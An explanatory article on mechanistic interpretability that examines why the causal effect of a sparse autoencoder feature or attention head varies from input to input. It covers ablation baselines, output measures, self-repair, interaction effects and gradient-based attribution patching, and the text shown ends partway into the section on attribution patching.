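# How the causal importance of a model's internal features varies across inputs

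## Features, interventions and the effect on a single input

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers to produce a score for every token that could come next. The numbers the layers compute along the way are the model's activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the activations represent and how they lead to the output, often by describing them in terms of features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that they treat as a single variable, such as one that takes high values when the text is about France.

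A feature's causal importance is the difference it makes to the model's output. To measure it, researchers change the feature, leave everything else as it was, and let the model finish its computation. The difference may be large on one input and close to zero on another, even when the feature is equally active on both. This is a problem for monitoring a model through a few features, or editing it by switching one off, because these methods usually rely on a single estimate of how much each feature matters.

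### Activations, the residual stream and logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of a residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads the vector through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer, carry information from one position's vector to another's.

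After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token and passes through 26 layers.

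### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Single entries of the residual stream seldom mean anything on their own. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the usual explanation: a model represents more features than it has directions, so it has to store them on top of one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network which researchers train to pull them apart. It takes an activation vector h and computes a value for each feature j in a large dictionary:

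zⱼ = σ(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the direction that the feature responds to, bⱼ is an offset, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The value zⱼ is how active feature j is, and the vector dⱼ is its decoder direction, the direction it contributes to the residual stream. The dictionaries are large; the Gemma-2-2B SAEs that Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* have about 65,000 features each.

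The copy is never exact, and the difference, e = h − ĥ, is called the reconstruction error. The usual score is the share of the activations' variance that ĥ explains, but the error can be worse than this score suggests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lay along one direction, dominated by a few abnormally large activations, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside it.

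Another check puts ĥ in place of h inside the running model and looks at the loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving the actual next token a low probability. *SharedSAE* (2026) expresses the result on a scale:

loss recovered = (loss with the mean vector − loss with ĥ) / (loss with the mean vector − loss with h)

A score of 1 means that the replacement does not make the predictions worse, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction works no better than using the average activation everywhere.

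### One ablation, step by step

Hoang and colleagues give the prompt "The city of Paris is located in the country of" as an example of factual recall. If feature j of an SAE placed after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active at the prompt's last token, we can ablate it by removing its contribution and then running the remaining layers.

1. Run the model on the prompt as far as layer 12 and take the vector h at the last token.
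2. Encode h with the SAE, note the value zⱼ, and decode everything to get ĥ.
3. Put ĥ in place of h, run the remaining layers, and write down the logit of "France".
4. Set zⱼ to zero and decode again, which gives ĥ − zⱼdⱼ. Put that in place of h, run the remaining layers, and write down the logit of "France" a second time.
5. Subtract the logit in step 4 from the logit in step 3.

With invented numbers: if the logit is 18.0 with the feature and 16.5 without it, the feature's effect on this input is +1.5. In general, for an input x and an output measure M, the per-input effect is

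Eⱼ(x) = M(x, with feature j) − M(x, without feature j)

A positive effect means that the feature increased the measure. Hoang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number in their paper is a negative effect under this definition. A useful feature lowers the loss, so setting M to minus the loss gives that feature a positive effect. The effect is then the rise in loss when the feature is removed, which Delisle and Tan call the feature's importance.

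Step 3 may look like a detour. Why not compare the ablated run with the untouched model? The trouble is that two things would then change at once, as the sum shows:

M(h) − M(ĥ − zⱼdⱼ) = [M(h) − M(ĥ)] + [M(ĥ) − M(ĥ − zⱼdⱼ)]

The first bracket is the effect of using the SAE at all, which Delisle and Tan measure separately as a rise in loss and call the splice cost. Only the second bracket is the effect of feature j. If the two are not separated, every feature's score includes the whole first bracket, even if the feature does nothing. The fair comparison is therefore between the reconstruction with the feature and the same reconstruction without it.

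One respectable alternative is to keep the reconstruction error in both runs by subtracting zⱼdⱼ directly from the original h and comparing the result with the untouched model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this method. Again, only the feature differs between the runs, and the model stays closer to its normal state. The two methods can give different answers because the later layers are nonlinear and start from different vectors.

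Guo and colleagues also report measurements for prompts much like the Paris one. They removed feature 99439 in Gemma-2-9B at every token but the first. On "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the probability of "Turkish" rose from 0.349 to 0.403. The probability of "Arabic" rose from 0.448 to 0.462 on a prompt about Lebanon, and the probability of "Italian" rose from 0.622 to 0.629 on one about Italy. The feature's effect is negative in all three cases, meaning that it had lowered the probability of the correct answer. The change in probability was about seven times as large for Turkish as for Italian, although the change to the activations was only about a third larger. Guo and colleagues picked the example after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how common they are.

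### Active, decodable, needed, sufficient

People who say that a feature "matters" on some input may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that it is active, that is, that zⱼ is above zero. The encoder computes zⱼ, so checking this requires no intervention. Most descriptions of features start from the texts on which a feature is most active and summarise what those texts have in common. Liu and Deng object that even an accurate summary cannot specify how the computation would change without the feature.

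Some fact about the input or the output may be decodable from a feature's activation. A probe, which is a simple statistical model, tests this by trying to predict the fact from the activation. But it can do well using information that the language model never uses. For the question about languages, Guo and colleagues ranked 39 features by a statistical score that was also observational. Removing the top-ranked feature moved the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Feature 99439 had a much larger effect but ranked 23rd, and removing it took an edit a quarter of the size. Across four models, the estimated effect of nudging a selected feature was typically 3 to 5% of what a linear probe implied. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates the features behind a probe's prediction separately from those that the model's output is sensitive to.

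Ablation tests whether the output changes when a feature is removed. Liu and Deng tested features whose decoder directions point towards a coherent group of tokens. Removing one shifted the logit of its associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features of matched size. These effects are large, but each was measured on the prompt where the feature is most active, so they don't establish what the feature does on other prompts.

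A null result is harder to interpret than a large effect because the model can compensate for what an experimenter disables. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses "backup" attention heads, which do little until another head is disabled and then make up for part of the loss, around 70% of it in one study the paper cites. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it, and explains that the model can recover the same information from another token. An effect of zero therefore means that the model could do without the feature on this input, given everything else that was present, but the feature may still have been contributing before it was ablated.

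Finally, a researcher may add the feature where it was absent or weak and see whether the behaviour appears. The usual method is steering, which adds a multiple of dⱼ to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that adding and removing a feature can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but adding only one does not produce it. If either A or B is enough, adding one produces the output, but removing one while the other is present changes nothing. Steering also takes the model away from the activations that ordinary text produces, a weakness that *Many Are My Names* acknowledges. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the model relies on it in normal use.

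### Baseline, output measure and position

Even with the question fixed, the size of the effect depends on choices that, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), papers often leave unstated.

Removing a feature means setting it to some other value, called the baseline. The simplest baseline is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model's components, since nothing makes it their neutral state. Zero is easier to defend for an SAE feature, because most SAE features are zero on most inputs. The main alternatives are the feature's mean over a dataset and its value on another input. Using the value from another input is called activation patching.

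These baselines measure different things. In discussing attention heads, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the present input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. A feature at its mean therefore has an effect of exactly zero under mean ablation, however heavily the model relies on it. Patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Suppose the replacement values come from the same prompt with "Tokyo" in place of "Paris". A feature that registers the request for a country has much the same value in both prompts, so patching it has almost no effect, while patching a Paris feature may well shift the answer from "France" towards "Japan". If the replacement prompt asked for the language of Paris instead, the results would be reversed. Heimersheim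 and Nanda generally prefer patching to ablation because the experimenter can choose which difference to test.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much grammatical accuracy dropped when individual units were ablated with each method. The correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 or higher in five model families, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

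Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by the damage caused by ablating them, then checked how many of the top 50 reappeared in a second SAE trained from a different random start. For GPT-2, about 6% reappeared with zero ablation. When they instead replaced each feature's value, wherever it was active, with random nonzero values from its own distribution, 83% did. The choice of baseline therefore largely determined which features ranked highest. They suggest that several features jointly rebuild the one dominant direction, while the rest of what they write cancels out. Removing one feature disrupts the cancellation, which raises the loss for reasons that have little to do with any information the feature carried. The problem was severe in GPT-2, Qwen and most of the Pythia models, and absent in the two Gemma models.

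The choice of output measure can change the results just as much. For example, a feature might add 2 to the logit of "France" and leave the other logits unchanged. This raises the probability of "France" from 17% to 60% on one prompt, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% on another where the model already strongly favors it. The two effects are equal in logits, but the first is about seventy times as large in probability. The choice of measure also affects the figures from Guo and colleagues, where the Turkish effect is seven times the Italian one in probability but about twelve times in log-probability.

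Heimersheim and Nanda tend to prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, because layers add to the residual stream and the logit difference is roughly linear in that sum. However, damage that only flattens the model's predictions can shrink the wrong answer's lead and look like an improvement. Probability can miss effects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task of naming the right person in a sentence. Two heads were already known to work against the right answer. When the replacement prompts swapped one name for another, the logit difference identified both heads, but probability identified only one. Accuracy is cruder still because it changes only when an answer flips.

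Position is the easiest choice to overlook. A feature has a separate value at every token, and the procedure above changed only the last one. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that for about a third of the feature and task pairs they had selected, removing the feature had a non-negligible estimated effect even though a probe at the final token predicted almost none. Nearly all of those features were active only earlier in the prompt. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. Suppressing a feature only at the spot in the image where it was most active had almost no effect on the classifier. Suppressing it across the whole image had a larger effect but never changed the predicted class.

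An experimenter can fix the baseline, the measure and the position in advance and report them, but can't select the inputs a model receives in use. Ablating feature j always moves the residual stream along the same line, dⱼ, by an amount that depends only on how active the feature is. But as Hoang and colleagues point out, this does not determine how the later layers respond, which can depend on the rest of the prompt. This raises the question of when one number can represent a feature's importance on all inputs.

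## What a global score averages away, and why effects vary

A single number can describe a feature's importance on every input only if the feature has the same effect on all of them. When the effect varies, researchers have to decide which aspect of it to report, and the usual choices can rank the same features in opposite orders.

### Ways to summarise a set of effects

Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to measure its estimand. For a researcher who has measured the per-input effect Eⱼ(x) on n inputs, the simplest estimand is the mean effect:

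mean effect = (1/n) Σ Eⱼ(x)

Positive and negative effects cancel in this sum. To prevent that, the researcher can drop the signs before averaging:

mean absolute effect = (1/n) Σ |Eⱼ(x)|

Unlike either of those numbers, the variance measures how much the effects differ from one another. It is the average squared difference between each effect and the mean effect. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the effects. Any of these numbers is a global score when computed over a whole dataset.

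The researcher can also average within a group of inputs, such as all prompts in French, to get a conditional effect. The idea comes from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, where it is usually called the conditional average treatment effect. Fu and Slough (2025), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, define it as the expected difference between the treated and untreated outcome among units that share some characteristic. The units must have had this characteristic before the treatment. If the conditional effects of two groups differ, the treatment effects are heterogeneous.

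Unlike a model, a patient can't be observed both with and without a drug under the same conditions, so one of the two outcomes always stays unknown. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, show this as a table with a question mark in every row. A randomised trial estimates only the drug's average effect. Suppose half of the patients in each arm of a trial recover. The results would be the same whether the drug did nothing or cured everyone who would have stayed ill and kept everyone else from recovering.

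Medical researchers report averages partly because they can't observe how the same patient would have done both with and without a treatment. An interpretability researcher can run a language model on the same prompt with and without a feature and measure the difference. Doing this for every prompt tested gives the whole spread of effects, so reporting only the average discards data the researcher already has.

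Hardt and Recht's condition that treating one unit must not change the effect on another still applies. Separate prompts meet it, but tokens in the same prompt don't, because removing a feature at one token can alter the computation at every later token. The sensible unit is therefore a whole prompt, together with a rule about where in the prompt to remove the feature. Even if we see the outcomes with and without the feature on the tested prompts, we don't know its effect on untested ones.

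### Three features on a thousand inputs

The summaries can differ widely, as in this invented example. Feature A adds 0.05 to the logit of the right answer on each of 1,000 inputs. Feature B adds 5 on ten inputs and nothing on the other 990. Feature C adds 2 on 500 inputs and subtracts 2 on the other 500.

| Summary (in logits) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 |
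| Standard deviation | 0 | about 0.5 | 2 |
| Largest absolute effect | 0.05 | 5 | 2 |

A and B tie on mean effect, and C ranks last. Someone who wanted to delete the least important features would therefore start with C, even though deleting it moves the logit by 2 on every input. Mean absolute effect ranks C first but still gives A and B the same score, because 1,000 effects of 0.05 and ten effects of 5 both total 50.

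The standard deviation does separate them. For B, the average squared effect is 10 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.25. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.0025, leaves a variance of 0.2475, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. But the standard deviation is a poor measure of importance on its own, because a feature that added exactly 2 on every input would score zero.

B is easy to miss in practice. It looks as negligible as A in both averages, and a random sample of 100 inputs would include none of the ten important ones about a third of the time.

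Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found the same pattern in a simpler setting, where "features" are the measurements that go into a model. Their model predicted mortality from 79 measurements of 14,407 people, and they computed how much each measurement contributed to each person's prediction. The standard bar chart of average magnitudes combines the size of an effect with how common it is. They plotted one dot per person instead, which showed that many medical tests mattered little overall but a great deal for a few people. The same value could also have different effects in different people. For example, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts at different ages.

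In another test, Lundberg and colleagues used a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the room label's contribution to that error changed visibly at the point of the swap.

Conditional effects can recover some of what an average loses if the groups are well chosen. If C's 500 positive effects all fall on questions and its 500 negative effects on statements, two conditional effects, +2 and −2, describe C completely. But if B's ten inputs are among 50 that contain a legal citation, its conditional effect is 1 for those 50 inputs and 0 for the rest. These two values are more informative than the overall average of 0.05, but B doesn't have an effect of 1 on any input.

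The variance shows how much a grouping has explained, because it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between the group means + average variance within groups

For B and the legal citations this is 0.2475 = 0.0475 + 0.2. The grouping accounts for only about a fifth of the variance, so the researcher should keep looking for what distinguishes the ten inputs from the other 40. *Effector* (2024), a software package for models of tabular data, automates this kind of search. It measures how much an average curve hides and uses that score to decide whether to split the data into regions. Groups found by searching the measured effects should be checked on new inputs, because some split will always look good by chance.

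### Averaging only where the feature is active

SAE features are inactive on most inputs, and leaving those inputs out of the average can change how features rank. If B is active only on its ten important inputs, its mean effect over active inputs is 5. If A and C are active everywhere, their means stay at 0.05 and 0. A and B tie in the full average, but B is clearly ahead when the average includes only active inputs. With absolute effects, C ranks first in the full average, but the order over active inputs is B, C, A.

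However, the example doesn't specify where B is active. If B is active on 100 inputs and matters on ten of them, averaging over only the active inputs gives 0.5, but if it is active on all 1,000, the average is still 0.05. Restricting the average to active inputs therefore helps only to the extent that activity predicts effect. It also ignores how often a feature is active. A feature active on a single input, with an effect of 5, would tie with B if B were active only on the ten inputs where it matters. The restriction is hard to justify under mean ablation, because ablating an inactive feature raises it from zero to its average value, which can also change the output.

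Guo and colleagues give a formula for how activity and effect combine. For small changes, and with the feature active at a single position, the effect of removing it is roughly its activation times the model's sensitivity:

Eⱼ(x) ≈ zⱼ(x) · sⱼ(x)

Here sⱼ(x) is the slope of the output measure along the feature's decoder direction on input x. (The approximation breaks down where the response levels off.) Averaging over inputs gives

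mean effect ≈ mean activation × mean sensitivity + covariance of activation and sensitivity

The covariance is positive if the feature tends to be active on the inputs where the model is most sensitive to it. Suppose B is active, at a value of 1, on only its ten inputs, and the sensitivity is 5 there and 0 elsewhere. The mean activation is 0.01 and the mean sensitivity is 0.05, so their product is 0.0005. The true mean effect is 0.05, a hundred times larger, and 99% of it comes from the covariance. If B is instead active at 1 on every input, the covariance is zero and the product equals the true mean effect.

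Guo and colleagues show that the covariance can have either sign and can exceed the first term when a feature is rarely active. It did so for a substantial share of the features they tested. A feature's average activity and the model's average sensitivity are therefore not enough to work out even the mean effect.

### Gates and redundancy

The layers after the feature are not linear, so its effect can vary with the sensitivity as well as the activation. If everything after the feature were a fixed linear function, the sensitivity would be the same on every input. The two toy circuits described earlier, one that needs both of its features and one that needs at least one of them, illustrate this. Let a be the feature of interest and b the other feature, each either 0 or 1.

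The circuit that needs both features acts as a gate:

y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *a* has an effect of 1 when *b* is present and 0 when *b* is absent, even though *a* is equally active in both cases.

The circuit that needs only one of them is redundant:

y = min(1, a + b)

Now a has an effect of 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is present.

In both formulas, a global score for a depends heavily on how often b is present when a is active. If b is present on 1% of the inputs where a is active, the mean effect of a on those inputs is 0.01 with the gate and 0.99 with the redundant pair. If b is present on 99% of them, the mean effect is 0.99 with the gate and 0.01 with the redundant pair, even though only the mix of inputs in the dataset has changed.

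Attention heads in real models show both patterns. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied activation patching between a clean prompt and a corrupted one. An experimenter can put a head's clean value into the corrupted run, or its corrupted value into the clean run. Many researchers have treated these as two ways of measuring the same thing. The gap between the two answers is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

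interaction = Y(all clean) − Y(only the head clean) − Y(only the head corrupted) + Y(all corrupted)

If a is the head and b is the rest of the model, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the gate and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later computation is linear, up to a constant, over the range between the two prompts. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of how much the head's output changes, how much everything that bypasses the head changes, and how sharply the later computation curves.

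One test used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". The head L9H9 helps copy that name to the output. Putting its clean value into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Putting its corrupted value into the clean run, the more common procedure, lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. An interaction of −2.281 accounts for the gap between the two effects.

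Heads that detect the repeated name behaved more like the gate. They had almost no effect when the rest of the model ran on a prompt without a repeated name, and nearly all of their contribution came from the interaction.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that two particular heads back each other up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested three backup heads with negative interactions, and these had about the same effect whether or not the heads they were supposed to replace were ablated. The score measures a head's interaction with everything else combined, so it can't identify which other head is involved.

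Effects can even change sign, so that the same heads help in one state of the model and hurt in another. An earlier study had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated.

These experiments change the model's state by intervention, but across a dataset, each input also puts the rest of the model in a different state. The size of the interaction depended on how different the prompts were. For a grammar task in which the two prompts differ by one word, the rankings from the two patching procedures had a correlation of 0.996. For name identification in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.15. Researchers also test interpretability methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written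 programs. The interaction was negligible everywhere in 99 of 129 of these models, so a method's success on those 99 doesn't show that it can handle the interaction.

### Compensation by later layers

A later component can also respond to the feature itself. In the simplest case, it reads a and adds g·a, where g is a negative number:

y = a + g·a = (1 + g)·a

If g is −0.6, removing a feature that directly contributes 0.5 lowers the output by only 0.2. Researchers call this self-repair because the model seems to compensate for the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct contribution, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

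Because g varies across inputs, self-repair shrinks effects by different factors and can change their order. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text, using a million tokens for several of the models they tested. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but its size varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They warn that averaging over the full dataset "hides a lot of important detail".

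One source of this variation is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with nothing but this step after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

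Suppose the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. If the original logit is 5, removing the head changes it by 0.10 − 0.51 = −0.41. The change is −0.21 if the logit is 15 and +0.09 if it is 30, so in the last case removing a helpful head appears to improve the prediction, even though the head contributes the same 0.5 each time. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. They also found that small sets of neurons contribute to self-repair by erasing what earlier components wrote, and that these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

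They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. Four models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons, the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters set the core to various points between its value on a statement and its value on the matching statement of the opposite kind. They expressed each point as a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the opposite value. They then measured how much each later direction r contributed to the verdict. Within this range, the contribution followed a straight line:

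Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues call the directions with negative slopes counterweights. On their account, the counterweights oppose the core all the time, and ablating the core's signal removes that opposition without switching anything on.

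Their account also explains why repair looks so irregular. If m is the midpoint of the core's two values and Δ is the value on the matching statement minus the value on the original, setting the core to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

If a core's value is 1 on a statement and −1 on its opposite, setting it to zero gives λ = 0 and removes the signal. If the two values are 3 and 1, setting it to zero gives λ = −2, well past the opposite value. The same ablation therefore disturbs the model quite differently for the two pairs.

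The evidence for a single mechanism is narrower than the claim. Ahmad and colleagues tested one type of judgement at one answer position, and a name-identification task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below the earlier estimate of 30%, but the two figures come from different interventions. The normalisation effect depends on shortening the residual stream, and moving a neuron to its opposite value does not necessarily shorten it.

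Another possible explanation is copy suppression, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) mentions. In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the score of a token that the model is already predicting, so ablating whatever produced the prediction also weakens the suppression.

### Attention and the softmax

A feature at one token can affect the prediction at another only if attention heads carry it there. For a single head, holding its attention fixed, the contribution to the answer's logit is roughly

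α(x) · zⱼ · c

Here α(x) is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last token to the token where the feature is active, and c is a constant set by the model's weights. Suppose a Paris feature has an activation of 2 in each of two prompts, and c is 1.5. The first prompt ends with a question about which country the city is in. The head may put 90% of its attention on "Paris", in which case the feature adds 2.7. The second mentions Paris in passing and ends with a question about something else. There the share may be 2%, in which case the feature adds 0.06.

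The model computes the attention shares, so other components can change a feature's effect by redirecting attention. In the name-identification task, some heads direct later heads' attention away from the repeated name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated one of these heads, the effects of two later heads that work against the right answer shrank by about half, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41.

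The last source of variation comes after the model has computed its logits. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, makes all tokens compete for a total of 1. If a feature adds δ to the logit of one token and leaves the others alone, that token's probability p becomes

p′ = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

The same increase in an answer's logit changes its probability less when the model is already confident in that answer. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.999. The effect also depends on which other answers the feature promotes. If a feature adds 2 to the logits of both "France" and "Germany", and these are the only plausible answers, their probabilities stay the same. If the only other plausible answer is "Spain", whose logit the feature doesn't change, the same feature can make "France" the top answer.

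For this reason Ahmad and colleagues worked with raw logits, noting that probabilities would make the measured effect depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Logits are the right choice for studying what a component contributes. Someone who wants to know whether the feature changes the model's output may still need the probability, even though part of the variation then comes from the competing tokens.

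### What varying effects can prove

When a feature's effect is large in one group of inputs and small in another, the difference can be evidence of how the feature works, but Fu and Slough's analysis shows that this kind of inference needs two conditions, which authors rarely state. In three leading political science journals in 2021, they found 125 quantitative articles that reported heterogeneous effects, and 82% of these treated them as evidence about a mechanism.

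A difference in effect between groups of inputs supports a proposed route only if the characteristic that defines the groups does not change the effect through any other route. Suppose a researcher thinks that the Paris feature affects the answer through one attention head, which attends to the city strongly in questions and weakly in stories, and finds that the feature has a larger effect in questions. This supports the proposed route only if no other path from the feature to the answer also differs between questions and stories. That is unlikely in a language model, because a change of wording affects nearly every component.

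The other condition is that the mechanism must act on the measured outcome directly, not through a further nonlinear step. Fu and Slough give the example of a campaign that affects people's inclination to vote. The inclination is (1 + Z)X₁ + X₂, where Z is 1 for people who receive the campaign and 0 for everyone else, X₁ is a normally distributed trait with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X₂ is a second trait that is either 0 or 1. People vote if their inclination is at least zero. The campaign's effect on inclination depends only on X₁, but the voting threshold makes its average effect on turnout differ with X₂. That effect is zero among people with X₂ = 0 and about −0.15 among people with X₂ = 1.

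The softmax can make a feature's effect on probability vary across prompts even when its effect on the logits is constant. A feature that adds 2 to the right answer's logit on every prompt raises that answer's probability by 0.38 if it starts at 0.5, but by less than 0.01 if it is already nearly 1. A researcher who compared the two groups of prompts might wrongly conclude that the feature belongs to a special mechanism for hard questions. Measuring the effect in logits avoids this problem, although the normalisation before the logits is also nonlinear.

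Finding no difference between groups proves even less. Fu and Slough note that the mechanism may be inactive, it may act equally on everyone, or the researcher may have chosen a characteristic unrelated to it. Feature A has the same effect in every possible group, yet it affects all 1,000 inputs. Feature C can have an average effect of zero in every group if each group contains as many positive effects as negative ones. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over political scientists here, because they can measure the spread of individual effects within each group, which would show that C is active.

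The same access lets researchers test the mechanism more directly. If a seems to matter only when b is present, they can switch b on in prompts where it was absent and measure the effect of a again. If the effect appears, b helps to control it, at least under that intervention. If it doesn't, b may only have been correlated with whatever controls the effect, or the effect may also require a third feature.

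## Measuring effects input by input: exact patching and gradient estimates

Tests like these require a separate effect for each input, often for thousands of features. Exact patching measures these effects directly by repeating the ablation procedure for every feature on every input. For N features and n inputs, this takes n(N + 1) runs, including one unmodified run per input for comparison.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion places to patch a neuron in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Ablating SAE features takes fewer runs, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M that have 32,768 features but allow at most 16 to be active at each token. Ablating every active feature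 one at a time therefore takes at most 16 runs per token, or up to 800,000 runs for 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an internal value changes. A backward pass, a calculation developers also use to train the model, computes this rate for every internal value at once.

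### Estimating an effect from a slope

For a fixed input, let M(z) be the output measure as a function of the feature's value z. A Taylor expansion approximates M near the current value:

M(z + δ) = M(z) + δ·M′(z) + ½δ²·M″(z) + …

Removing the feature means δ = −z. If we keep only the first-order term, M(0) ≈ M(z) − z·M′(z), so the effect is

E(x) = M(z) − M(0) ≈ z · M′(z)

This is the earlier formula of activation times sensitivity. The slope for feature j comes from the gradient of M with respect to the residual stream, projected onto the feature's decoder direction:

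M′(zⱼ) = ∇ₕM · dⱼ

One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every feature on that input. If the replacement values come from another prompt, a second forward pass supplies them, and δ becomes the difference between the two values. (Kramár and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their effects have the opposite sign.)

The gradient estimate saves more computation when there are more features to measure, because each input still needs its own backward pass. For 10,000 features on one input, exact ablation takes 10,001 forward passes, and the estimate takes one forward and one backward pass. For one feature on 10,000 inputs, exact ablation takes 20,000 forward passes and the estimate takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes, so there is no reason to use the estimate.

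The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between z and 0. To see how it fails otherwise, take

f(a) = min(1, 2a)

At a = 1 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is 1 × 0 = 0. But ablating a lowers f from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. At a = 0.4 the gradient is 2, and the estimate of 0.8 is correct. A researcher who relied on the gradient would conclude that the feature matters when it is weakly active but not when it is strongly active, although its true effect never falls as a increases.

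Averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 1 solves the problem. The slope is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 1, and multiplying by the change in a gives the correct effect of 1. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

E(x) = z · ∫₀¹ M′(tz) dt

This method is called integrated gradients. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, which introduces some error. For example, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 average 1, but those at 0, 1/3 and 2/3 average 4/3. Each point also needs its own forward and backward pass for every feature, so most of the reduction in computation is lost. Some circuit-discovery methods move all components along the path together, but this no longer isolates any one component's effect.

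Gradients can also overstate an effect. In the earlier gate, y = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope with respect to a is 1. The estimated effect of removing a is therefore a drop of 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.1.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues tested how well attribution patching finds the components with the largest effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It was much more efficient than the other methods they tried, but it missed some important components.

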